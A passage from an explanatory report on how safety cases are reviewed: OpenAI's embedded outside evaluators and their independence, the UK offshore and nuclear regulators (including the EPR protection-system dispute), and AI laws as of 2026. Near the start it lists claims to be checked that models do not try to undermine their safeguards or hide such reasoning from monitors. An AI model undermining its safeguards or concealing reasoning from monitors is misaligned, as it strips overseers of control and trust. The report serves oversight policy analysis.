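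A narrow scope can be reasonable. Apollo's four claims are that training did not encourage models to undermine their safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are precise, important and hard to establish, and four months is a short time to examine them. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The closest to such a check is a planned second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, which would look at how test results affect model release decisions.

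Outside reviewers may also have limited access to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

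OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. The first point is fair, and an assessor who asks to speak to a particular engineer may well get permission. But assessors can only ask for people they know about, and an employee with something awkward to report is unlikely to come forward if the employer has to be told first.

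Apollo's terms for publishing are better than the July pilot's. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons but has agreed not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

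Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI ignored a warning from one of its monitors. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the record, the public will learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Readers could reasonably hold this against OpenAI. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since an employee may be mistaken. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes that if OpenAI limits the supporting evidence, other researchers may struggle to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

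Mother Jones argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't disinterested, but it is right that assessors need the freedom to choose their questions to be independent. TheZvi, who welcomes the agreements, also finds that they fall short of Altman's promise. The results could still be useful. If Apollo reports that training encouraged models to undermine their safeguards, readers will have good reason to believe it, because OpenAI would not have wanted that finding. A favourable report will need more careful reading, since the company chose which models and staff Apollo could see.

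### Who pays the assessor

An assessor with generous access may still be reluctant to criticise a client it can't afford to lose. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many organisations that assess AI are small and can easily come to depend on fees from the companies whose products they examine. They add that assessors who used to work for an AI company may own shares in it that they can't yet sell, and that others may hope to work there later.

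Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen as a warning. The accounting firm audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, the auditors ignored them, and Enron's collapse in the early 2000s destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. Koivula and Tlaie also cite research on financial auditing which found that such incentives bias auditors' findings in management's favour even where there is no fraud.

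Germany's TÜV inspection bodies trace back to a steam boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865. Afterwards, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect boilers and insure them. Boiler owners paid for the inspections, but because the association also insured the boilers, it stood to lose money if its inspectors missed a crack. Nobody bears a comparable loss for a mistaken review of an AI safety case, apart from the damage to the reviewer's reputation.

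Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI shows how complicated these ties can become. According to a report that TheZvi mentions, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. One could argue that declining shows Goodfire's independence, or that a company that might become OpenAI's subsidiary is a poor choice to assess it. TheZvi thinks the work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI. It may be good safety research, but it is a weak basis for telling the public that an independent body has checked OpenAI's models.

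### Employees who talk to assessors

Outside assessors depend on people inside the company to tell them where to look. This dependence came into dispute in 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators.

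OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers believe that OpenAI fired them for speaking up about safety and that the stated reasons were a pretext. OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns, and says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. It did not publish details, so outsiders can't determine who is right.

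A company has to be able to punish employees who leak its secrets, including to well-meaning recipients. But the dismissals may discourage others from talking to assessors even if they were fully justified, because employees can't see exactly where the line is. Ten random interviews have about a 65% chance of uncovering a problem that one employee in ten would mention. If fear reduces that share to one in fifty, the same interviews would uncover it only

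1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

of the time, and the assessor would have no way of knowing that anything had changed.

It would help if OpenAI published a list of what any employee may tell an embedded assessor without asking first. Employees would then know what they could safely say, and the company could still punish real leaks. The three former researchers think the company is moving in the other direction. Balesni recalled that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, and that he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

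These negotiations were possible because OpenAI decides whether an assessment takes place. At least one body at Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, can ask for a review that the company's managers might not want, although it did not use this power for the August 2026 risk report. British defence policy goes further by requiring or recommending that the head of a project seek an independent auditor's opinion. This gives some protection against managers avoiding a review they expect to go badly, because they would have to explain why they had not asked for one.

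## How regulators review a case and accept or refuse it

Regulator acceptance is a public authority's decision that a safety case is good enough for the activity to go ahead. A regulator can review a case without being invited. Suppose a public authority licensed robots in hospitals. The linen cart's manufacturer would have to hand over the record of failed runs, and the hospital could not switch the cart on until the authority had accepted the safety case. The authority could also refuse the case, whereas a third-party assessor who finds it unconvincing can only report this and hope that somebody acts. A year after accepting the case, the authority could return to check that the night porters still have the training specified in it.

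British regulators of oil platforms and nuclear reactors can demand evidence, refuse permission and return later. Most authorities that deal with AI have only some of these powers.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. The platform had a system of work permits that should have told the night shift about the missing valve.

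Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster made 106 recommendations. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, 57 of them were for HSE, the workplace safety regulator, and 40 were for the operators. The central one was to require operators to submit a safety case for every offshore installation and get HSE's approval. Operators had to show that they had identified the major hazards and taken suitable measures against them, that workers would have a temporary refuge and a way to escape, and that the permit system was adequate.

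The government also changed the regulator. Until 1991 the Department of Energy was responsible for both offshore safety and oil production. Barrell (1992) records that responsibility for safety then passed to the employment secretary, and that HSE set up a single Offshore Safety Division. An official who is also responsible for production may feel pressure to accept a weak safety case, as a manager with a delivery deadline might.

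The first offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992. After November 1995, it was an offence to run an installation without an accepted safety case. Hudson, who worked at HSE, wrote in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* that assessing all the cases was a "huge undertaking" for the regulator.

### What acceptance certifies

The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) guidance for its inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, describes acceptance as a professional judgement that the document contains the required information and a reasoned case for health and safety. Acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". The regulations are also narrow in scope. According to HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006), their main aim is to reduce the risk that major accidents pose to people who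 work offshore.

An inspector can refuse a case for several reasons. The operator's method of finding hazards may be so poor that its decisions about risk are probably invalid. Its management system may be unlikely to keep the operator within the law, or its audits may be unlikely to reveal problems. The operator may also have left out a further safety measure that it could reasonably have taken. If the case reveals a significant breach of the law, the operator must include a plan to correct it.

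Inspectors judge the argument, but HSE does not ask them to investigate every claim. HSE interprets the operator's duty to "demonstrate" safety as a duty to show it, not to prove it. Inspectors accept a case based on the document and the operator's clarifications, and "no verification is involved" at that stage. An inspector may therefore accept a statement that the fire pumps work without checking them.

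Other parts of the regime make up for some of this. Operators must run a verification scheme, in which independent and competent people check that safety-critical equipment is suitable and in good repair. The person who examines a part may not also repair it. HSE inspects these arrangements and can act against an operator whose examiners lack competence or independence.

Operators also have a legal duty to conform to their accepted safety case. If an operator promises in its case that two fire pumps will always be available, and an inspector finds that one has been broken for months, the operator has broken its commitment. The inspector doesn't have to reargue whether one pump might be enough. HSE treats a deliberately misleading case as a serious offence, since the basis for accepting it was false. An AI developer that promised in a safety case to review urgent alerts within an hour would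 have a much stronger reason to do so if missing the deadline were an offence.

An operator planning a major modification has to send HSE a revised case in advance. It may start building before HSE has finished assessing the revision, but it may not operate the modified installation until HSE has accepted the revised case. HSE can also comment on a new platform while it is still a design. The operator may consider those comments and change nothing, but HSE could later refuse the case after the platform has been built.

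### How British inspectors review a reactor design

Nuclear inspectors examine the evidence in much more depth. *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a review that starts before anyone has chosen a site, when changing the design is still cheap. A company asks the government for a review of its reactor and agrees to pay ONR's costs. ONR allows about a year to agree the scope, a year to look for fundamental problems and two years to examine the details.

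ONR judges the design against its published Safety Assessment Principles, so the company can find out beforehand what inspectors will look for. Inspectors give priority to the overall balance of safety rather than treating the principles as a checklist. A company may depart from a principle if it can show that another approach is equally safe.

ONR can also decline to review a proposal that is too narrow. For example, a company might want an opinion on one distinctive safety system without supplying enough information about the rest of the plant for ONR to make a meaningful assessment. DeepMind's outside reviewers had a similar objection to an AI system's safety case because it relied mainly on tests of the language model alone.

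Inspectors review the company's main claims and arguments broadly, then follow a sample down to the evidence rather than repeating the whole analysis. They sample mostly in areas where a weakness would be very serious, but also in some less important areas and some where the risks seem poorly controlled. They can commission independent calculations to check the company's results. The company keeps a master list of the current version of every document, so everyone can tell later which safety case ONR assessed.

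Inspectors put their questions in writing and grade them.

| Kind of question | Reason for raising it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Query | Inspectors need an explanation or more information. | Answer. The query doesn't imply a fault. |
| Regulatory Observation | Inspectors see a potential shortfall. | Submit a plan and do new work. |
| Regulatory Issue | Inspectors see a serious shortfall that could prevent acceptance. | Submit a plan and do new work before ONR can accept the design. |

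A badly answered query can become an observation or an issue. ONR publishes both, along with the company's plans for resolving them, so outsiders can follow a disagreement before it is settled.

The review can end in three main ways. ONR may confirm that it accepts the design, or refuse because of a significant shortfall. It may also give an interim confirmation with a list of serious but solvable problems, for which the company must have a credible plan. Smaller matters can stay open even after full acceptance if they depend on the site, the operator or equipment that nobody has built yet. ONR records these as "assessment findings", which the future operator must resolve.

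Design acceptance lasts ten years and is not legally binding. A company could skip the review and apply directly for a site licence. ONR's legal power comes at the later stages, since nobody may install a reactor without a licence, and the licence holder needs further permission before starting construction that matters for nuclear safety. Companies find the voluntary review worth paying for because ONR undertakes not to reassess what it has already accepted unless something changes.

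### The EPR's protection systems

The EPR, a large reactor from the French companies EDF and Areva, was the first design to complete this process. Its review began in 2007, when the nuclear inspectors still belonged to HSE. A reactor's control systems run it in normal conditions, and its protection systems act when something goes wrong, for example by shutting it down. The two need to be independent, because a protection system is little use if it fails together with the control system.

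On 16 April 2009, the inspectors raised a formal Regulatory Issue about the EPR's control and instrumentation systems. In the letter, the Health and Safety Executive's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), they judged the design overly complex and warned that the problem could prevent acceptance. Class 1 systems are those most important to safety. In the EPR, lower-class systems could send instructions to the Class 1 protection system, whereas the usual British practice was to let information flow only outwards from such a system. The control room also had no Class 1 displays or manual controls.

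The inspectors objected most specifically to the reliability figures. EDF and Areva had two computer-based systems to protect the reactor, and claimed that the main one would fail at most once in 100,000 demands and the backup once in 10,000. Multiplying the figures gives a probability that both will fail of

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹,

or one in a billion.

The companies could multiply like this only if the two systems failed independently. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. Suppose that one failure of the main system in a hundred also disabled the backup. The chance that both fail would then be

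10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷,

a hundred times the companies' figure. The inspectors had reasons to suspect a connection of this sort, since the same company had originally developed both systems and there were many links between them.

Even the separate figures were hard to believe. Under nuclear standards and guidance, nobody could normally claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a computer-based system, but EDF and Areva had claimed one in 100,000 for the main system. As far as the inspectors knew, the backup's makers had not followed the nuclear standards for protection systems at all. The operator of Sizewell B, an existing British plant, had combined a computer with a simpler hardwired system and claimed one failure in 10 million demands for the most frequent faults. The EPR's designers claimed one in a billion, a hundred times better, with two computer-based systems.

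EDF and Areva could not easily lower the figures either, because their own analysis suggested that more credible values would bring the reactor's calculated risk close to HSE's limits or above them. The safety case therefore depended on numbers that the inspectors thought very difficult, if not impossible, to justify.

Besides objecting, the inspectors listed the principles the companies had not shown they met, set out what the companies had to explain or change, and asked for a plan by 22 May and a full response by the end of August. They also mentioned a possible solution, a backup without computers. The designers had included one in the EPR under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland, which suggested that it was reasonably practicable in Britain too.

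In November 2009, British, French and Finnish regulators jointly stated that the EPR's original design did not comply with the principle of independence because of the complex connections between its control and safety systems (ASN, *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, 2009). Areva replied that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the reactor (World Nuclear News, *Focus on EPR's systems*).

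Areva had a point, since the regulators had no evidence that the EPR would fail. But the companies had to show that it was safe, and their argument relied on an independence that the design lacked.

The companies changed the design. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* describes the new arrangement:

- Information on the network flows one way, from the Class 1 systems to those of lower classes.
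- The control room has Class 1 displays and controls, including simple hardwired ones.
- Important control systems meet the standards for Class 2 instead of Class 3.
- The companies claim less reliability for each computer platform, and a new safety system without computers makes up the difference.

In 2010 HSE closed the Regulatory Issue and treated the remaining work as a less serious observation. But the new backup was still mainly a proposal, and nobody had yet worked it into the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) found the case broadly adequate but still called for proof that the backup differed enough from the computers, and for a justification of the lower reliability figures, separately and in combination.

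In December 2011, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gave the whole reactor an interim confirmation with 31 unresolved issues. One concerned the lessons of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, which happened after the companies had submitted their evidence. No safety-related construction could begin until ONR was satisfied on all 31. ONR gave full acceptance a year later. According to its *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012), the review had led to 82 design changes in total. The company planning to build the first British EPRs, at Hinkley Point in Somerset, had received its site licence a few weeks earlier, but it still needed separate permission to start construction.

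The inspectors found the fault in the protection systems without operating a reactor, by comparing the argument with the design and noticing that a calculation assumed something the drawings contradicted. Finding it early in Britain also helped. World Nuclear News pointed out that changes were harder for the Finnish and French EPRs because their construction was already well advanced.

### Three objections to relying on regulators

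The most obvious objection is that inspectors who read only a sample will miss faults. For the EPR, the companies supplied over 3,500 documents. Suppose the inspectors had read a random tenth of them. They would have missed a fault confined to one document 90% of the time. But they would have missed a weakness that appeared in 20 documents, such as a habit of treating connected systems as independent, only

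0.9²⁰ = 12%

of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at finding bad habits than isolated mistakes, and ONR uses it partly to reveal weaknesses that run through the whole case. Inspectors improve on these odds by choosing the most dangerous parts instead of sampling at random.

This only partly answers the objection, because a single isolated mistake can cause a disaster. The operator remains responsible for finding such mistakes, even after the regulator accepts the case. ONR's sampling also has a weakness, because ONR tells the company in advance what it intends to examine so that the company can prepare the documents. ONR warns companies not to treat the sample as the whole job, but a company short of time has a reason to polish the parts that inspectors will read. Keeping part of the sample secret until late in the review would reduce that temptation.

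Critics also doubt that regulators have enough skilled people, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) own account of its EPR review supports them. ONR admits in its *Summary of the detailed design assessment* (2011) that the work took longer than planned, partly because it was short of staff early on and had spread them over several reactor designs. By then it had spent about £23.5 million on the EPR, almost a third of it on outside technical support, and had asked more than 1,600 formal questions. Nuclear Engineering International puts the eventual cost at around £32 million, which ONR charged to the industry.

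A regulator that can charge fees can buy the expertise it lacks and still make the decision itself. It can also share the work with regulators abroad, as the three countries did over the EPR. Both are harder with AI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. An AI regulator would often find that the contractors it needed already worked for the companies under review.

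Time is an even bigger difficulty. A reactor may run for 60 years, so a four-year review is a small part of its life, but a leading AI model may be out of date within months. An AI regulator could copy the offshore regime and accept a case for how a company develops and operates its models, then require a revision for each major change. The definition of a major change would have to leave out minor updates so that officials could keep up with the revisions, but include new models, because otherwise the first acceptance would soon mean very little.

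The third objection is that inspectors who spend years with a company come to see things its way. ONR held about 500 technical meetings with EDF and Areva, and it counted the completed review as its own achievement as well as theirs. Officials in that position may find it hard to refuse the case at the end. The company also has more ways to challenge a decision than the public does. It can ask ONR for a formal review of the process behind the decision, while members of the public can send comments.

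The 82 design changes suggest that contact with the engineers didn't make the inspectors passive, although nobody can know how many more changes inspectors who didn't know the engineers would have demanded. Friendly contact can also help, because an engineer who trusts an inspector may mention a problem that isn't in the documents. Publishing the objections is the best safeguard, because ONR's inspectors couldn't quietly drop a formal issue that other regulators and the press had already read.

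### What the AI laws ask for

As of December 2026, no general law in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to have a safety case accepted before releasing a frontier model. Existing and proposed measures differ mainly in whether anyone must judge the developer's argument and whether anyone can stop a release.

| Measure | Does anyone judge the argument for safety? | Can anyone refuse? |
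|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The European Commission can, but doesn't have to before release. | The Commission can act against a model, normally after release. |
| California's SB 53 | No. The state enforces publication and reporting. | No |
| California's SB 813 | Designated assessors could, if someone engages them. | No |
| California's AB 1405 | No. It sets rules for auditors. | No |
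| Illinois' SB 315 | Only if auditors look beyond compliance. | The auditors can't. |
| New York's RAISE Act | No. The state enforces publication and reporting. | No |
| White House accord | Outside auditors may, if a company asks them to. | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Not yet. It is still a bill in Congress. | Not yet |

The European rules come closest to a safety case regime. A company that has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send the Commission's AI Office a model report before it puts one of the most capable models on the market. The report functions as a safety case because the company must explain in it why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the AI Act.

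Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An oil company may not start operating if it hears nothing from HSE, but an AI developer that has sent in its report may release its model without a reply from the AI Office. If the AI Office is short of staff, a model can therefore be released before officials have examined the developer's argument, whereas the offshore rule would delay the release. The Commission can recall a model, but while a developer can withdraw an online service in minutes, it can't collect the copies that people have downloaded.

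California's SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them and tell the state about serious incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. A developer that follows a weak framework would be within the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

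The other state measures are two California bills about the people who do the checking. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described them in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* in September 2026, when they had passed the legislature and were waiting for the governor's decision. According to Lehane (2026), SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create rules on registration, independence, transparency and accountability for AI auditors. These rules could improve the quality of reviews, and a state might later build on them by making a review mandatory. As Lehane describes them, though, neither bill requires a developer to convince anyone that its model is safe.

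Illinois will require audits from 2028. If auditors only check compliance, the audits will add little to a law like California's. If they must also judge whether a company's framework is adequate, someone outside the company will finally have a duty to assess the safety argument. In either case, auditors will be able to report a failure but won't have the power to forbid a release.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still because it is voluntary, and breaking it would not be illegal. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed it and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

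Lehane wants Congress to go further, with mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, security and incident reporting. An executive at a leading AI company himself, he acknowledges that such companies "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks. He also calls for shared "safety bars" that determine when development should slow or stop. But the measures he lists for the national framework don't include an authority that must accept a developer's case before release, so it is unclear who would decide that a company had failed to meet them.

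### Refusal without a published standard

In mid-2026, American officials showed that a government can restrict AI models without any of these laws. In May, the Trump administration was considering an order that would let officials examine new models before release. Hatheway objected that the review might have no consequences, because it would not necessarily block a model, and that the companies under review might help design the review. The existing federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had only voluntary agreements with developers.

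A month later, a former White House adviser on AI made the opposite complaint in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, arguing that the president's June order had turned a nominally voluntary testing programme into a licensing system in practice. According to this account, the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The author complains that nobody, including the officials responsible for granting permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it.

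The essay is a piece of advocacy, and its author states that it doesn't represent the views of OpenAI, one of the two companies affected. The author accepts that the dangers are serious and that the government had to do something, so the essay isn't an argument against regulation. The author objects that officials had the power to refuse before they had a standard or enough experts to write one. The testing programme was also classified, so the public might never see the standard even if it existed.

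Without a standard for judging safety cases, a developer can't tell which evidence to collect and may spend months on tests that officials don't care about. An outsider can't tell whether officials refused a model because it was dangerous, because they disliked the company or because they had no time to look at it. No one can check whether two companies with similar models received the same treatment. Approval is no easier to interpret. Hyperdimensional predicted that officials would keep saying no until they had a standard, but OpenAI began to roll out its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether officials had found a standard, gained confidence in the safeguards or given in to pressure.

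Officials could fairly reply that a new danger may appear before the rules are finished. If a model can break into well-defended computers, it is reasonable to hold it back first and write the standard afterwards. Some details also have to stay secret, because a full list of the tests would help attackers and might help a developer train its model to pass. Delay is costly for companies, which recover much of what they spend on a model in the first few months after release, but their losses can't outweigh a serious enough risk to everyone else.

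The lack of a complete rulebook justifies a temporary refusal better than an unexplained one. British nuclear inspectors had no complete rulebook for the EPR reactor and relied on professional judgement. But their 2009 letter named the reliability figures they didn't believe, the principles at stake, the actions they wanted and the deadline, so EDF and Areva could dispute each point or change the design. American officials, who also lacked a complete rulebook, could have given Anthropic and OpenAI a similar letter and published a version without the sensitive details.
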